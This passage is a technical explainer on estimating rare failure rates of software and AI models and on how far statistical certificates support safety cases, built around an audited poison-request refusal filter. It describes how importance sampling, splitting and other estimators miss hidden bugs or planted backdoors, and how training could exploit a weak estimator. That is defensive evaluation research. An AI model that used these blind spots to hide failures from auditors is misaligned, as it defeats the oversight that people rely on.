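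Finding and fixing faults during testing still leaves the rare ones, because the frequent faults appear first. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, raising the average time to the next failure by a factor of 3.6 took almost 12 times as much total testing.

Prior belief can make up for too little testing, but the conclusion then depends mainly on that belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for a million more. That person must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began. Such confidence would have to come from analysis of the design, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses that put the probability of accidents very low often turn out to be wrong.

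Another proposed remedy is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But some inputs are hard for every team, so the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli point out that even if joint failures occurred once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely show none. They cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. An auditor who multiplies the failure rates of a model and its backup also assumes that the two fail independently.

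Butler and Finelli see two options, accepting moderate requirements or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and like neither. The first option is better than they suggest. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that forbid assuming safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. About 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support that rate with 95% confidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

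The number of uses matters as much as the failure rate. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can reach the ultrareliable range for a system that receives one input a month, if testers can run ten inputs a second. The expected wait for a failure in testing is then only 16 days. A bank that makes 1,000 loan decisions a year is in a similar position. A small model can process a million draws quickly, and if none fails and the draws resemble real applicants, the expected number of failures is at most about 0.003 a year.

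Faster computers let testers demonstrate lower failure rates, but they have also made other errors more important. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and simulation now allows far longer tests. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment works and judges the outputs correctly. After 100 million draws without a failure, the statistical upper bound on the failure rate is three in 100 million, but few auditors could be that sure that their sampler has no bug.

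Developers of language models have recently had some success measuring moderate rates of misbehaviour. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI replays past conversations with it and counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a study of four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any data from real use. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), when a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was right 92% of the time about whether it would rise or fall.

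AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that the method can't reliably detect behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur almost 5,000 times a day.

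## Estimating failure rates too low to sample directly

An auditor can get below the 3/N limit of plain sampling without more draws only by adding information, such as a guess about where the failures are or knowledge of the model's weights. Five kinds of method do this. Some have produced estimates of a few in a trillion, but most can be wrong by many orders of magnitude with no sign of it in the results.

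### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws completions from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Write P(z) for the probability of a completion z under the original sampling distribution and R(z) for its probability under the new one. Each failing draw counts as P(z)/R(z) of a failure:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of P(z)/R(z) over the failing draws

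If a failing completion is 100 times as likely under R as under P, it counts as one hundredth of a failure. As long as R can produce every failing completion that P can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many runs is the true rate.

In the earlier linear model with 1,000 features, if only the first feature is fixed, the output changes when at most 249 of the other 999 are 1. This has a probability of about 3 × 10^−59 under uniform sampling. If we instead draw each free feature as 1 with probability 1/4, about half of the draws fail, and 10,000 draws estimate the true rate with a standard error of about 4% of that rate.

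This works because we know which way to push the features. Now suppose a bug also makes the model change its output whenever features 2 to 31 are all 1. Under uniform sampling this happens about once in a billion draws, so the true failure rate rises to about 10^−9. Under the new distribution it happens about once in 10^18 draws. The auditor will almost certainly miss these failures and again report a rate of 3 × 10^−59 with a standard error of 4%, when the true rate is more than 10^49 times higher.

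The estimate is still unbiased, because a run that did hit the bug would return a very large estimate that offsets the low ones, but this doesn't help an auditor who does only one run. Importance sampling can certify that a model fails too often, but not that it fails rarely enough. An estimate that is never negative and is right on average can exceed 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of runs, so an estimate of 10^−4 shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at least 5 × 10^−6.

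A common precaution is to take half of the N draws from the original distribution. Each failure then has a weight of at most 2, so a single one can't distort the estimate much. But only the draws from the original distribution protect against failures that nobody anticipated. If they contain no such failures, the upper limit on the rate of these failures is about 6/N, which is higher than for plain sampling.

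In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the method to language models. They keep the request fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words produces a harmful answer. Their R is an unsafe version of the same model, made by adding to its internal signals a vector that pushes it away from refusing. Both versions assign a probability to every answer, so the ratio P/R is easy to compute.

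The tests covered five models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74% of them received at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random draws. Estimates from 1,000 draws of the unsafe version mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws. However, the comparison left out requests for which the ordinary draws contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the estimates' accuracy at rates far below one in 10,000.

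For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was 5 × 10^−12. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings of that request, it was 1.5 × 10^−3, about 300 million times higher. Even if the first estimate is correct, a developer can learn almost nothing from it about how the model will respond to users who word the request differently.

The method also depends on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate can't fall much below that rate, however safe the model is. If the judge overlooks one type of harm, the estimate leaves that type out.

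### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It needs a score that shows how close a completion is to failing, such as the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. The output changes when this difference rises above zero. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, with L₀ set to minus infinity,

Pr[ score ≥ 0 ] = the product over k of Pr[ score ≥ L_k, given score ≥ L_(k−1) ]

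A failure rate of 10^−9 thus becomes nine steps of one in ten. With 1,000 completions per step, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 random completions and find the level that the 100 highest scores reach.
2. Discard the other 900 and make ten copies of each survivor.
3. Change each copy in small random steps, for instance by redrawing a few free features, and undo any step that takes the score below the level. This spreads the copies over the completions above the level.
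4. Find the level that the top 100 now reach, and repeat.

If the top 100 in the ninth population are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. With 20 small steps per copy, this takes about 161,000 model runs, while plain sampling needs a billion on average to find one failure. The typical error would be about 28% if the 1,000 completions at each stage were independent. But they start as copies of only 100 survivors, so the error is larger if the small steps don't move them far enough apart.

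The technique dates from 1951. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, where they estimated how often random changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it.

Splitting doesn't require knowing where the failures are, but the score has to rise as completions get closer to them. In the 1,000-feature model, the shortfall of ones is a good score, and splitting reaches the known failures in about 59 steps. This score doesn't help find the bug, because a completion with 29 of the 30 features at 1 scores the same as any other completion with the same sum. The search also moves towards completions with few ones, where the bug is even rarer, so the estimate is again about 3 × 10^−59. A planted backdoor would normally be just as hard to find this way.

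Splitting is hard to apply to text because replacing one word can change the score abruptly. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) instead split on the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its scores for the next word. They fit a smooth distribution to the activations from real inputs and search within it. Any difference between the fitted distribution and the real one directly affects the estimate, and some activations the search reaches may not correspond to any text. They describe their results as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

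### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Jones and colleagues use the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast the riskiest ones in a large deployment. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability gives information even about requests that have not yet produced that behaviour.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. Then −log Q(n) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at this rate, one request in 10,000 will have a probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above about 1.7%.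 Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

The researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests, for four versions of Anthropic's Claude. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, while those from a normal curve fitted to all the scores were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. About 72% of the researchers' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% of the time for the normal curve.

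The chance of at least one bad answer during a deployment can be high even when no single request is very risky. Tests on 1,000 requests were used to forecast this chance for deployments of up to 500,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude. But because it sampled at most 500 answers per request, the lowest rate it could detect was 0.2%.

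A forecast that is usually within a factor of ten is useful to a developer deciding whether a model needs more work before release. But it has no confidence level, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. They also assume that test and deployment requests come from the same source. If users find a new kind of request after release, the ten riskiest requests from the test may be a poor guide to its risk.

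A classifier that always gives the same output for the same completion has no elicitation probability, but an auditor could extrapolate from its scores. In the 1,000-feature model, the number of ones closely follows a normal curve. Extending that curve to 249 ones gives a failure rate of about 10^−56, which is roughly 340 times too high because small departures from the curve grow in the far tail. The ordinary scores also give no evidence of the bug.

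### Reading the rate from the model's internals

Knowing how a model works can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare failure rate. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Estimating the three rates separately takes about three million samples, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. This saving depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

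Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested a milder assumption of independence. They estimated how often small language models with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token (a word or part of one), given random tokens as input. Some of their input distributions hold certain tokens fixed, such as an opening "if", so those inputs are completions in the sense used here. They chose next tokens with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, as measured on 4.3 billion random inputs, and allowed each method only 65,536 model runs.

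The method that uses the model's internals splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method beat plain sampling, but two versions of importance sampling did better. Fitting a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token.

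However, the importance samplers often found no input that produced the target token, and so returned zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with a measure that accepts zeros and needs no such adjustment. In their results, recombining activations never returns zero but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting has less bias, but its error varies widely between tokens.

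Which of these two methods is better depends on how much worse underestimates are than overestimates. When the two were weighted about equally, splitting scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombining activations scored better because it mostly overestimates. Penalizing underestimates more seems more relevant to a safety audit. Neither method is precise, since the spread of errors across tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The reference values are also rough at the bottom of the range, where 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four hits.

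Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running it. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and use the weights to calculate, layer by layer, the average and spread of the signals, how the signals vary together, and how far they depart from a normal distribution.

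They tested this on simple layered networks with 256 neurons per layer and random, untrained weights. For estimating average outputs with the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error on networks with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

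The advantage was larger for rare events. For networks with four hidden layers, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. It outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. This is the clearest evidence so far that analysing a network's weights can give better probability estimates than sampling.

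The accompanying theorem covers the average error over networks with random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. Training also creates patterns that the method doesn't track. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the method would need extra guidance, updated throughout training, on which patterns to follow. The paper also says its program often takes longer than sampling, despite doing less arithmetic, because the researchers have not optimised it.

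These methods are still far from handling real systems. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has fully explained. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a long-term plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. That requires an estimator whose errors training can't exploit, since training would otherwise reward any model whose catastrophes the estimator misses.

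### Counting the failing completions

If an auditor can write the model as a logical formula, they can use the approximate model counting described earlier to estimate the number of failing completions to within a factor of 1 + ε, however rare they are. A count of zero proves that the feature set is sufficient.

The counter would include the bug that made the other estimates fail, even if nobody suspected it, because the bug is part of the model and therefore part of the formula. However, completing the count might be impractical. The bug alone affects 2^969 completions, and the counter would need about 960 random parity constraints, each on about 500 variables, to reduce them to a number it can list.

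Researchers have applied model counting only to small networks. Narodytska and colleagues' audit of Anchors used networks with only three internal blocks, yet their formulas contained 80,000 to 290,000 clauses (separate logical conditions). The encodings in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* grow only polynomially with the size of the model, so the main obstacle is solving the formula rather than writing it.

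Both papers counted the completions that keep the output, so an auditor looking for rare failures has to count the completions that change it instead. If every combination of free values is allowed, the total number of completions is known exactly, and only the count of those that change the output is approximate.

### Choosing between them

| Method | Access needed | Guarantee | If the assumption fails | Largest models tested |
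|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Probability of each draw under both distributions; often the weights too | Right on average over many runs; a lower bound on the rate | Misses whole groups of failures and reports a rate that is too low | Language models with up to 14 billion parameters |
| Multilevel splitting | A score that rises towards failure | Right on average in its ideal form | Searches in the wrong place, or copies stay too similar | Four-layer language model, for the version on activations |
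| Tail extrapolation | An elicitation probability for each test request | None, only past forecast errors | Wrong in either direction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Model internals | Weights or activations | An average over random networks, for one method | Wrong in either direction | Four-layer language model; random networks with 256 neurons per layer |
| Counting failures | The whole model as a formula | Within a factor of 1 + ε, with confidence 1−α; zero is a proof | Runs out of time and gives no answer | Binarized networks with about 25 neurons per layer |

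Counting has the best guarantee, but it works only on the smallest models. Its failures are usually easy to notice, with the one exception of a formula that doesn't match the model in use. The methods that work on large language models can't certify a low failure rate, but importance sampling and splitting are still worth running because they may find an actual failure.

Using several methods helps only if they have different weaknesses. Importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation from scores would all give a tiny failure rate for the linear model with the bug, because all three rely on the weighted sum. Wu and Hilton describe a case where searching fails but reasoning about the model works. In their example, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code, and will almost never produce a given code. No feasible search can find an input that does, so importance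 sampling returns zero and a model counter would run out of time. But someone who knows that the model computes a hash can treat its output as random and estimate the probability as about 2^−256 without running the model.

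## What a statistical certificate supports in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and car makers and hospitals have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes using sandboxes during research, testing alignment and monitoring closely while staff use a model, and safeguarding against misuse after release.

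*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: an argument, the evidence for it, an objective that defines "safe enough", and a scope that states where the argument holds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines a case that a model can't give useful help to cyberattackers. It breaks the main claim into more specific ones until evidence can support each directly, and adds "defeaters", reasons the evidence might not support a claim.

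Feakins and colleagues object that one claim in that template, that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. They also think that many safety cases for AI depend too much on developers finding nothing wrong before release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests are only one part of the case. Both objections apply to statistical certificates, which are evidence from tests and need an argument to connect them to safety.

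### A filter that should refuse

Suppose a company screens requests to its language model with a classifier that returns "refuse" or "allow". The classifier should refuse requests for help making poisons. An auditor collects 200 such requests, all of which the classifier refuses. One is "Tell me how to make an untraceable poison". For this request, a search returns the set {"how", "to", "make", "poison"}. The auditor then draws 299 new completions, in which a language model fills in the other four words. The classifier refuses all of them, so the auditor certifies with 95% confidence that the set has a precision of at least 0.99. The auditor does the same for the other 199 requests, each with its own set.

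The company wants to conclude that the classifier will keep refusing such requests when people word them differently. It needs six premises:

1. The completions were independent draws from the stated sampling distribution.
2. The confidence level accounts for the search and for the number of certificates.
3. In real use, the free words vary roughly as they do in the sample.
4. The 200 requests represent the ones that matter.
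5. The tolerated failure rate is acceptable, given the harm.
6. The classifier in use is the one that the auditor tested.

### Independent draws

A program that redraws each free word with a fresh random number meets the first premise almost exactly, but a language model may not. If the auditor asks it for 23 rewordings at a time, those in a batch may share a theme and so tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case, 13 batches of 23 provide only 13 independent draws, and the 95% limit on the failure rate is 21% instead of 1%.

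Engineers who rely on records of real use have more trouble assuming independence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that repeatedly decides during a journey whether a self-driving car should intervene. They treat independence as an approximation at best, because consecutive decisions may influence one another. Even small departures from independence can matter a great deal, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious reliability claims for that case.

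Our auditor can avoid most of the problem by requesting each completion in a separate call with a new random seed. Publishing the sampler and the seeds also lets other people repeat the draws. To check for clustering, the auditor can test a weaker feature set, for which some completions fail, and see whether the failures occur in the same batches.

### Confidence in 200 certificates at once

Drawing new completions after the search accounts for how each set was chosen, but not for the number of certificates. Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being false, so up to ten of the 200 could be false on average. If every set had a precision just below 0.99, the chance of issuing no false certificate would be 0.95^200, or about one in 28,500.

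For 95% confidence in all 200 together, the Bonferroni correction allows each certificate an error probability of 0.05/200, or 0.00025. With no failures, this takes

N ≥ ln(0.00025) / ln(0.99), or 826 draws per request

The total rises from 59,800 draws to 165,200. The auditor can instead keep the 299 draws per request and make a weaker claim, that at most 15 of the 200 certificates are false. This also holds with 95% confidence if the samples for different requests are independent.

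If the search found no good set for 60 out of 260 requests and the auditor reports only the other 200, every certificate may be true even though the method failed on 23% of requests. The auditor could also rerun failed tests with new seeds, or switch to a sampler that changes fewer words. Nobody could detect any of this from the published numbers. The auditor can address these problems by fixing the requests, the sampler, the number of draws and the pass mark in advance, and then publishing a log of every run.

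### Free words in real use

People who want a recipe for poison may use slang, misspell words or say that the recipe is for a novel, so their wording differs from what a language model produces when it fills gaps. The certificate doesn't cover rewordings that drop any of the fixed words. For those that keep them all, the transfer bound from earlier limits the failure rate to B times the certified one, but B is hard to estimate for text and may be enormous. The argument also doesn't cover someone who deliberately searches for a wording that works. Stopping that person takes a worst-case guarantee, such as a proof or a smoothed model.

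The company can defend the premise for ordinary users by collecting real requests that contain the fixed words and checking what the classifier does with them. After a refusal, though, reviewers can't see what the user would have done with an answer, so they have to judge the request by its text. Salako and Muhammad point out a similar problem with driving monitors. If a monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, engineers can't tell from the log whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their model of traffic.

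### Requests that matter, and what an average hides

If the 200 requests are a random sample of the poison requests that the company receives, the auditor can also draw a conclusion about the rest. The auditor then has to split the 5% risk equally between two steps. In the first, 895 draws per request without a failure give 97.5% confidence that all 200 sets have a precision of at least 0.99. In the second, success on all 200 requests gives 97.5% confidence that the search finds such a set for at least 98.1% of all poison requests.

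The classifier may do anything on the remaining 1.9% of requests. These could be the requests that matter most, such as those in a language that few of the reviewers read. If a group makes up 1% of requests, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of including none of them.

An average over inputs, such as the global precision of Bassan and colleagues, can hide such a group completely. Suppose the company draws one completion for each of many random requests and reports that the output stays the same 99% of the time. This figure fits a classifier for which every request's set has a precision of 0.99. It also fits one for which 99% of the requests have fully sufficient sets and the other 1% have sets that fix nothing, because almost every completion changes the output:

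0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

With one completion per request, the auditor can't tell these two classifiers apart, however many requests the sample contains. Two completions per request are enough, because both completions change the output on about one request in 10,000 for the first classifier and about one in 100 for the second.

If the company uses a single feature set for all requests, the hidden group can be even larger. Consider a group of requests with the same fixed values, half of which the classifier refuses and half of which it allows. The fixed features don't help predict the output within this group, but a random request and a random completion from it still agree half the time. Global precision can therefore be 0.99 even if 2% of requests are in such groups, since 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. If the company averages over all its traffic and only one request in 1,000 concerns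 poisons, the feature set could reach this precision without helping to predict the output on any poison request.

An auditor who knows which groups matter can sample each one separately. *CUBICS* (2026), a framework for safety-relevant machine-learning components, estimates failure probabilities for each situation instead of a single average. If an auditor takes 666 draws from each of 40 combinations of language and topic (26,640 in total) and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that every group's average failure rate is at most 1%.

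A statistical certificate can still miss failures in groups that nobody thought of. Certificates in control engineering have the same limit. They show that a controller's safety conditions hold everywhere except in a small region, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) notes that nothing is guaranteed inside that region. More samples shrink the region, but it is small only in the sense that samples rarely fall in it, and the system may spend much of its time there.

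### How many failures are acceptable

If the classifier receives 10,000 requests of the certified kind each day, a failure rate of 1% lets 100 of them through. That rate would be excellent for a spam filter, but whether it is acceptable for a poison filter depends on what happens to those 100 requests. If the company relies on the classifier being only one of several safeguards, it has to measure how many of those requests the next safeguard stops, because a wording that gets past one may also get past the other.

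The company also has to count different kinds of failure separately. Salako and Muhammad give an example log of 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. A coarser log would show only four failures. They find that an assessor using coarse data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. For the filter, a missed poison request is much worse than a refused question about rat poison, so a single combined error rate is of little use.

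Sampling alone cannot show that a failure rate is acceptable. That also requires estimates of the harm per failure and the number of uses, and a decision by someone with the authority to accept the risk. For very low target rates, testing may not be able to show that the system meets the target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recognises this limit but still highly recommends statistical testing for software at the standard's strictest level.

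### The same model

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. After such an update, the auditor has to start counting again, as after retraining. The company can also alter the classifier's behaviour without changing the model, for example by adjusting the score at which the classifier refuses.

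Repeating the test takes little compute, and the auditor may be able to reuse the old completions. The sampler drew them without using the classifier, so they are also a valid random sample for a new version of the classifier, as long as nobody used them to train or select it. The auditor then just runs the new version on the stored completions and counts the failures again. The auditor can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, along with all the settings, to show which version the certificate covers.

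### What the explanation adds to a direct test

The audit takes 179,000 runs, with 895 draws for each of 200 requests. It shows that if we pick a random poison request and redraw its free words, the classifier changes its output at most 2.8% of the time. This limit allows for up to 1.83% of requests having no good set and the others failing at most 1% of the time. The auditor could have reached the same limit by redrawing each of 106 random requests once and seeing no failures. If 179,000 requests passed the same test, the limit would be below two in 100,000. Repeated draws per request do show that failures aren't concentrated on any of the 200, but they are an inefficient way to bound the overall rate.

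In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) found the same for a different kind of explanation, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that describes a language model's internal signals as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The patterns are often easier to interpret than the raw signals. They replace the signals in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and use this patched model to bound the original model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts text.

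The direct way is to apply Hoeffding's formula to the original model. If the loss varies over a range of width Δ, then with confidence 1−α

true loss ≤ measured loss + Δ · √( ln(1/α) / (2N) )

The bound through the autoencoder starts from

true loss ≤ loss of the patched model + reconstruction gap + Δ · η

The reconstruction gap is the average difference in loss between the original model and the patched one. The patched model in the first term may use only patterns that appeared in an earlier calibration run, and η is the share of inputs that need other patterns. The auditor must estimate all three terms from samples and add a margin for each. At 95% confidence, these margins add up to 3.6 times the margin of the direct bound, so matching that margin would take about 13 times as many samples. The gap and η loosen the bound further.

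Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is the tightest, but reply that it bypasses the autoencoder and so can't show whether the autoencoder preserves the model's behaviour. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, their indirect bounds were better than the loss from guessing uniformly among all possible tokens. In Llama-3-8B, later layers were much easier to certify. The reply is fair, since the two bounds measure different things. But uniform guessing is easy for a language model to beat, and the reconstruction gap on its own seems a more direct measure of what the autoencoder preserves.

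A similar reply can be made for feature sets, because an error rate doesn't show which features are enough to produce an output. Suppose one team wrote all 200 test requests and ended each with "step by step", and the classifier has learned to refuse anything containing that phrase. It makes no mistakes in a direct test on these requests. A search for small sufficient sets would return {"step", "by", "step"} with a precision of 1. This perfect certificate would be evidence against the system, because it would show readers that the classifier refuses for a bad reason.

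Even when the set of fixed words looks sensible, very high precision may mean that the classifier reacts to those words and ignores what the person is asking. For example, "Teach me how to make children avoid poison" is a completion of the earlier request that keeps all four fixed words, and the classifier should allow it. If the classifier refuses, the auditor counts the refusal as an agreement, and the estimated precision goes up.

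The explanation may not reveal everything the classifier relies on, so the reply goes too far if it depends on that. A true certificate for {"how", "to", "make", "poison"} wouldn't reveal that "step by step" is also enough for a refusal, as with income and citizenship in the earlier loan example. Explanations are useful for finding bad reasons and suggesting new tests. The company should test the outputs directly to get an upper limit on the error rate.

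### Adding prior evidence

The company may also want to know the probability that the next 10,000 uses will go well. Calculating it requires a prior distribution. A uniform prior is convenient, but *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that it can be dangerously optimistic when tests show few or no failures, because it adds unjustified assumptions.

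Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer assumptions. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method reports the worst result under any prior that fits them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of someone who is 90% confident that a failure probability is below 0.001. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, analyse expert claims of this kind. Before any tests, the worst prior puts the failure rate at 0.001 with probability 0.9 and at 1 with probability 0.1. The chance that the next use fails is then

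0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

The 10% doubt contributes over 100 times as much as the claimed failure rate. A few tests without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1, but the worst-case prior can then assign that 10% probability to a lower failure rate that is consistent with the tests.

Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from the belief that a program may have no faults at all. Let p be the prior probability that the failure rate is exactly zero, and let x be the failure rate otherwise. After k tests without a failure, the probability of m further uses without a failure is

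[ p + (1 − p)(1 − x)^(k+m) ] / [ p + (1 − p)(1 − x)^k ]

The method uses the x that minimizes this. A very large x would already have caused a failure in the tests, and a very small one would do little harm later, so the worst value lies in between. When m equals k, the minimum is 2√p/(1 + √p). The table gives results after 10,000 tests without a failure.

| Belief before the tests | Next 10,000 uses all clean | Next million uses all clean |
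|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 50% | 1% |
| p = 0.1, worst case | at least 48% | at least 10.7% |
| p = 0.5, worst case | at least 83% | at least 51.6% |
| p = 0.9, worst case | at least 97% | at least 90.5% |

The tests add a great deal to the prior belief for the next 10,000 uses but almost nothing for the next million, so the claim about the next million depends almost entirely on the evidence behind p. A single failure reduces all the worst-case figures to zero, because it shows that the program has a fault and the assessor has stated no belief about how bad the program is in that case.

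*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many more tests an assessor needs when assuming less about the prior. To claim a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will all be failure-free, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free tests. If the assessor commits only to the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, the number rises to 46,861. With one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The paper also cites an earlier result that, after a fault is fixed, keeping the failure in the count and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the count.

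Conservative Bayesian inference depends on good evidence for its prior. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to check whether following software standards justifies confidence that a program has no faults. It is hard to see what would justify such confidence for a neural network. For most feature sets found by sampling, p, the prior probability that the set never fails, should be close to zero, because the search tries to remove features until failures become too common. The method is better suited to a set that a verifier has proved sufficient. The auditor then only needs to ask whether the verifier has a bug, and random draws without failures are useful evidence about that.

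### Which claims hold up

The filter's audit supports some claims much better than others. The table assumes 895 clean draws for each of the 200 requests.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under the stated sampler, all 200 sets have a precision of at least 0.99 | Supported, with 97.5% confidence | The auditor controls the draws and the search |
| The search finds such a set for at least 98.1% of poison requests | Supported under stated assumptions | The 200 requests must be a random sample of them |
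| In use, at most 5% of completions of these 200 requests change the output | Supported under stated assumptions | B must be at most 5, and the model must stay the same |
| The next million uses have a given chance of no failures | Supported under stated assumptions | The prior belief needs its own evidence |
| The refusals are correct | Unsupported | Precision measures agreement with the original output |
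| The classifier responds only to the fixed words | Unsupported | Other words may also be enough for a refusal |
| No rewording gets past the classifier | Unsupported | The draws limit how common failures are, and an attacker needs only one |

### What a certificate should report

A reader can judge the six premises only if the auditor records enough detail. For the driving monitor, Salako and Muhammad describe logging the software version, the inputs needed to judge each decision later, and the driving conditions. The auditor needs to keep a similar record for the filter.

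| Item | Entry for the filter |
|---|---|
| Model | Fingerprint of the weights, refusal threshold, any processing of the text |
| Explained inputs | 200 poison requests, how the auditor chose them, and how many others the search failed on |
| Feature sets | The fixed words for each request, the search method, and the date when the auditor settled on them |
| Sampling distribution | The language model and instructions that produced the completions, the random seeds, and some example completions |
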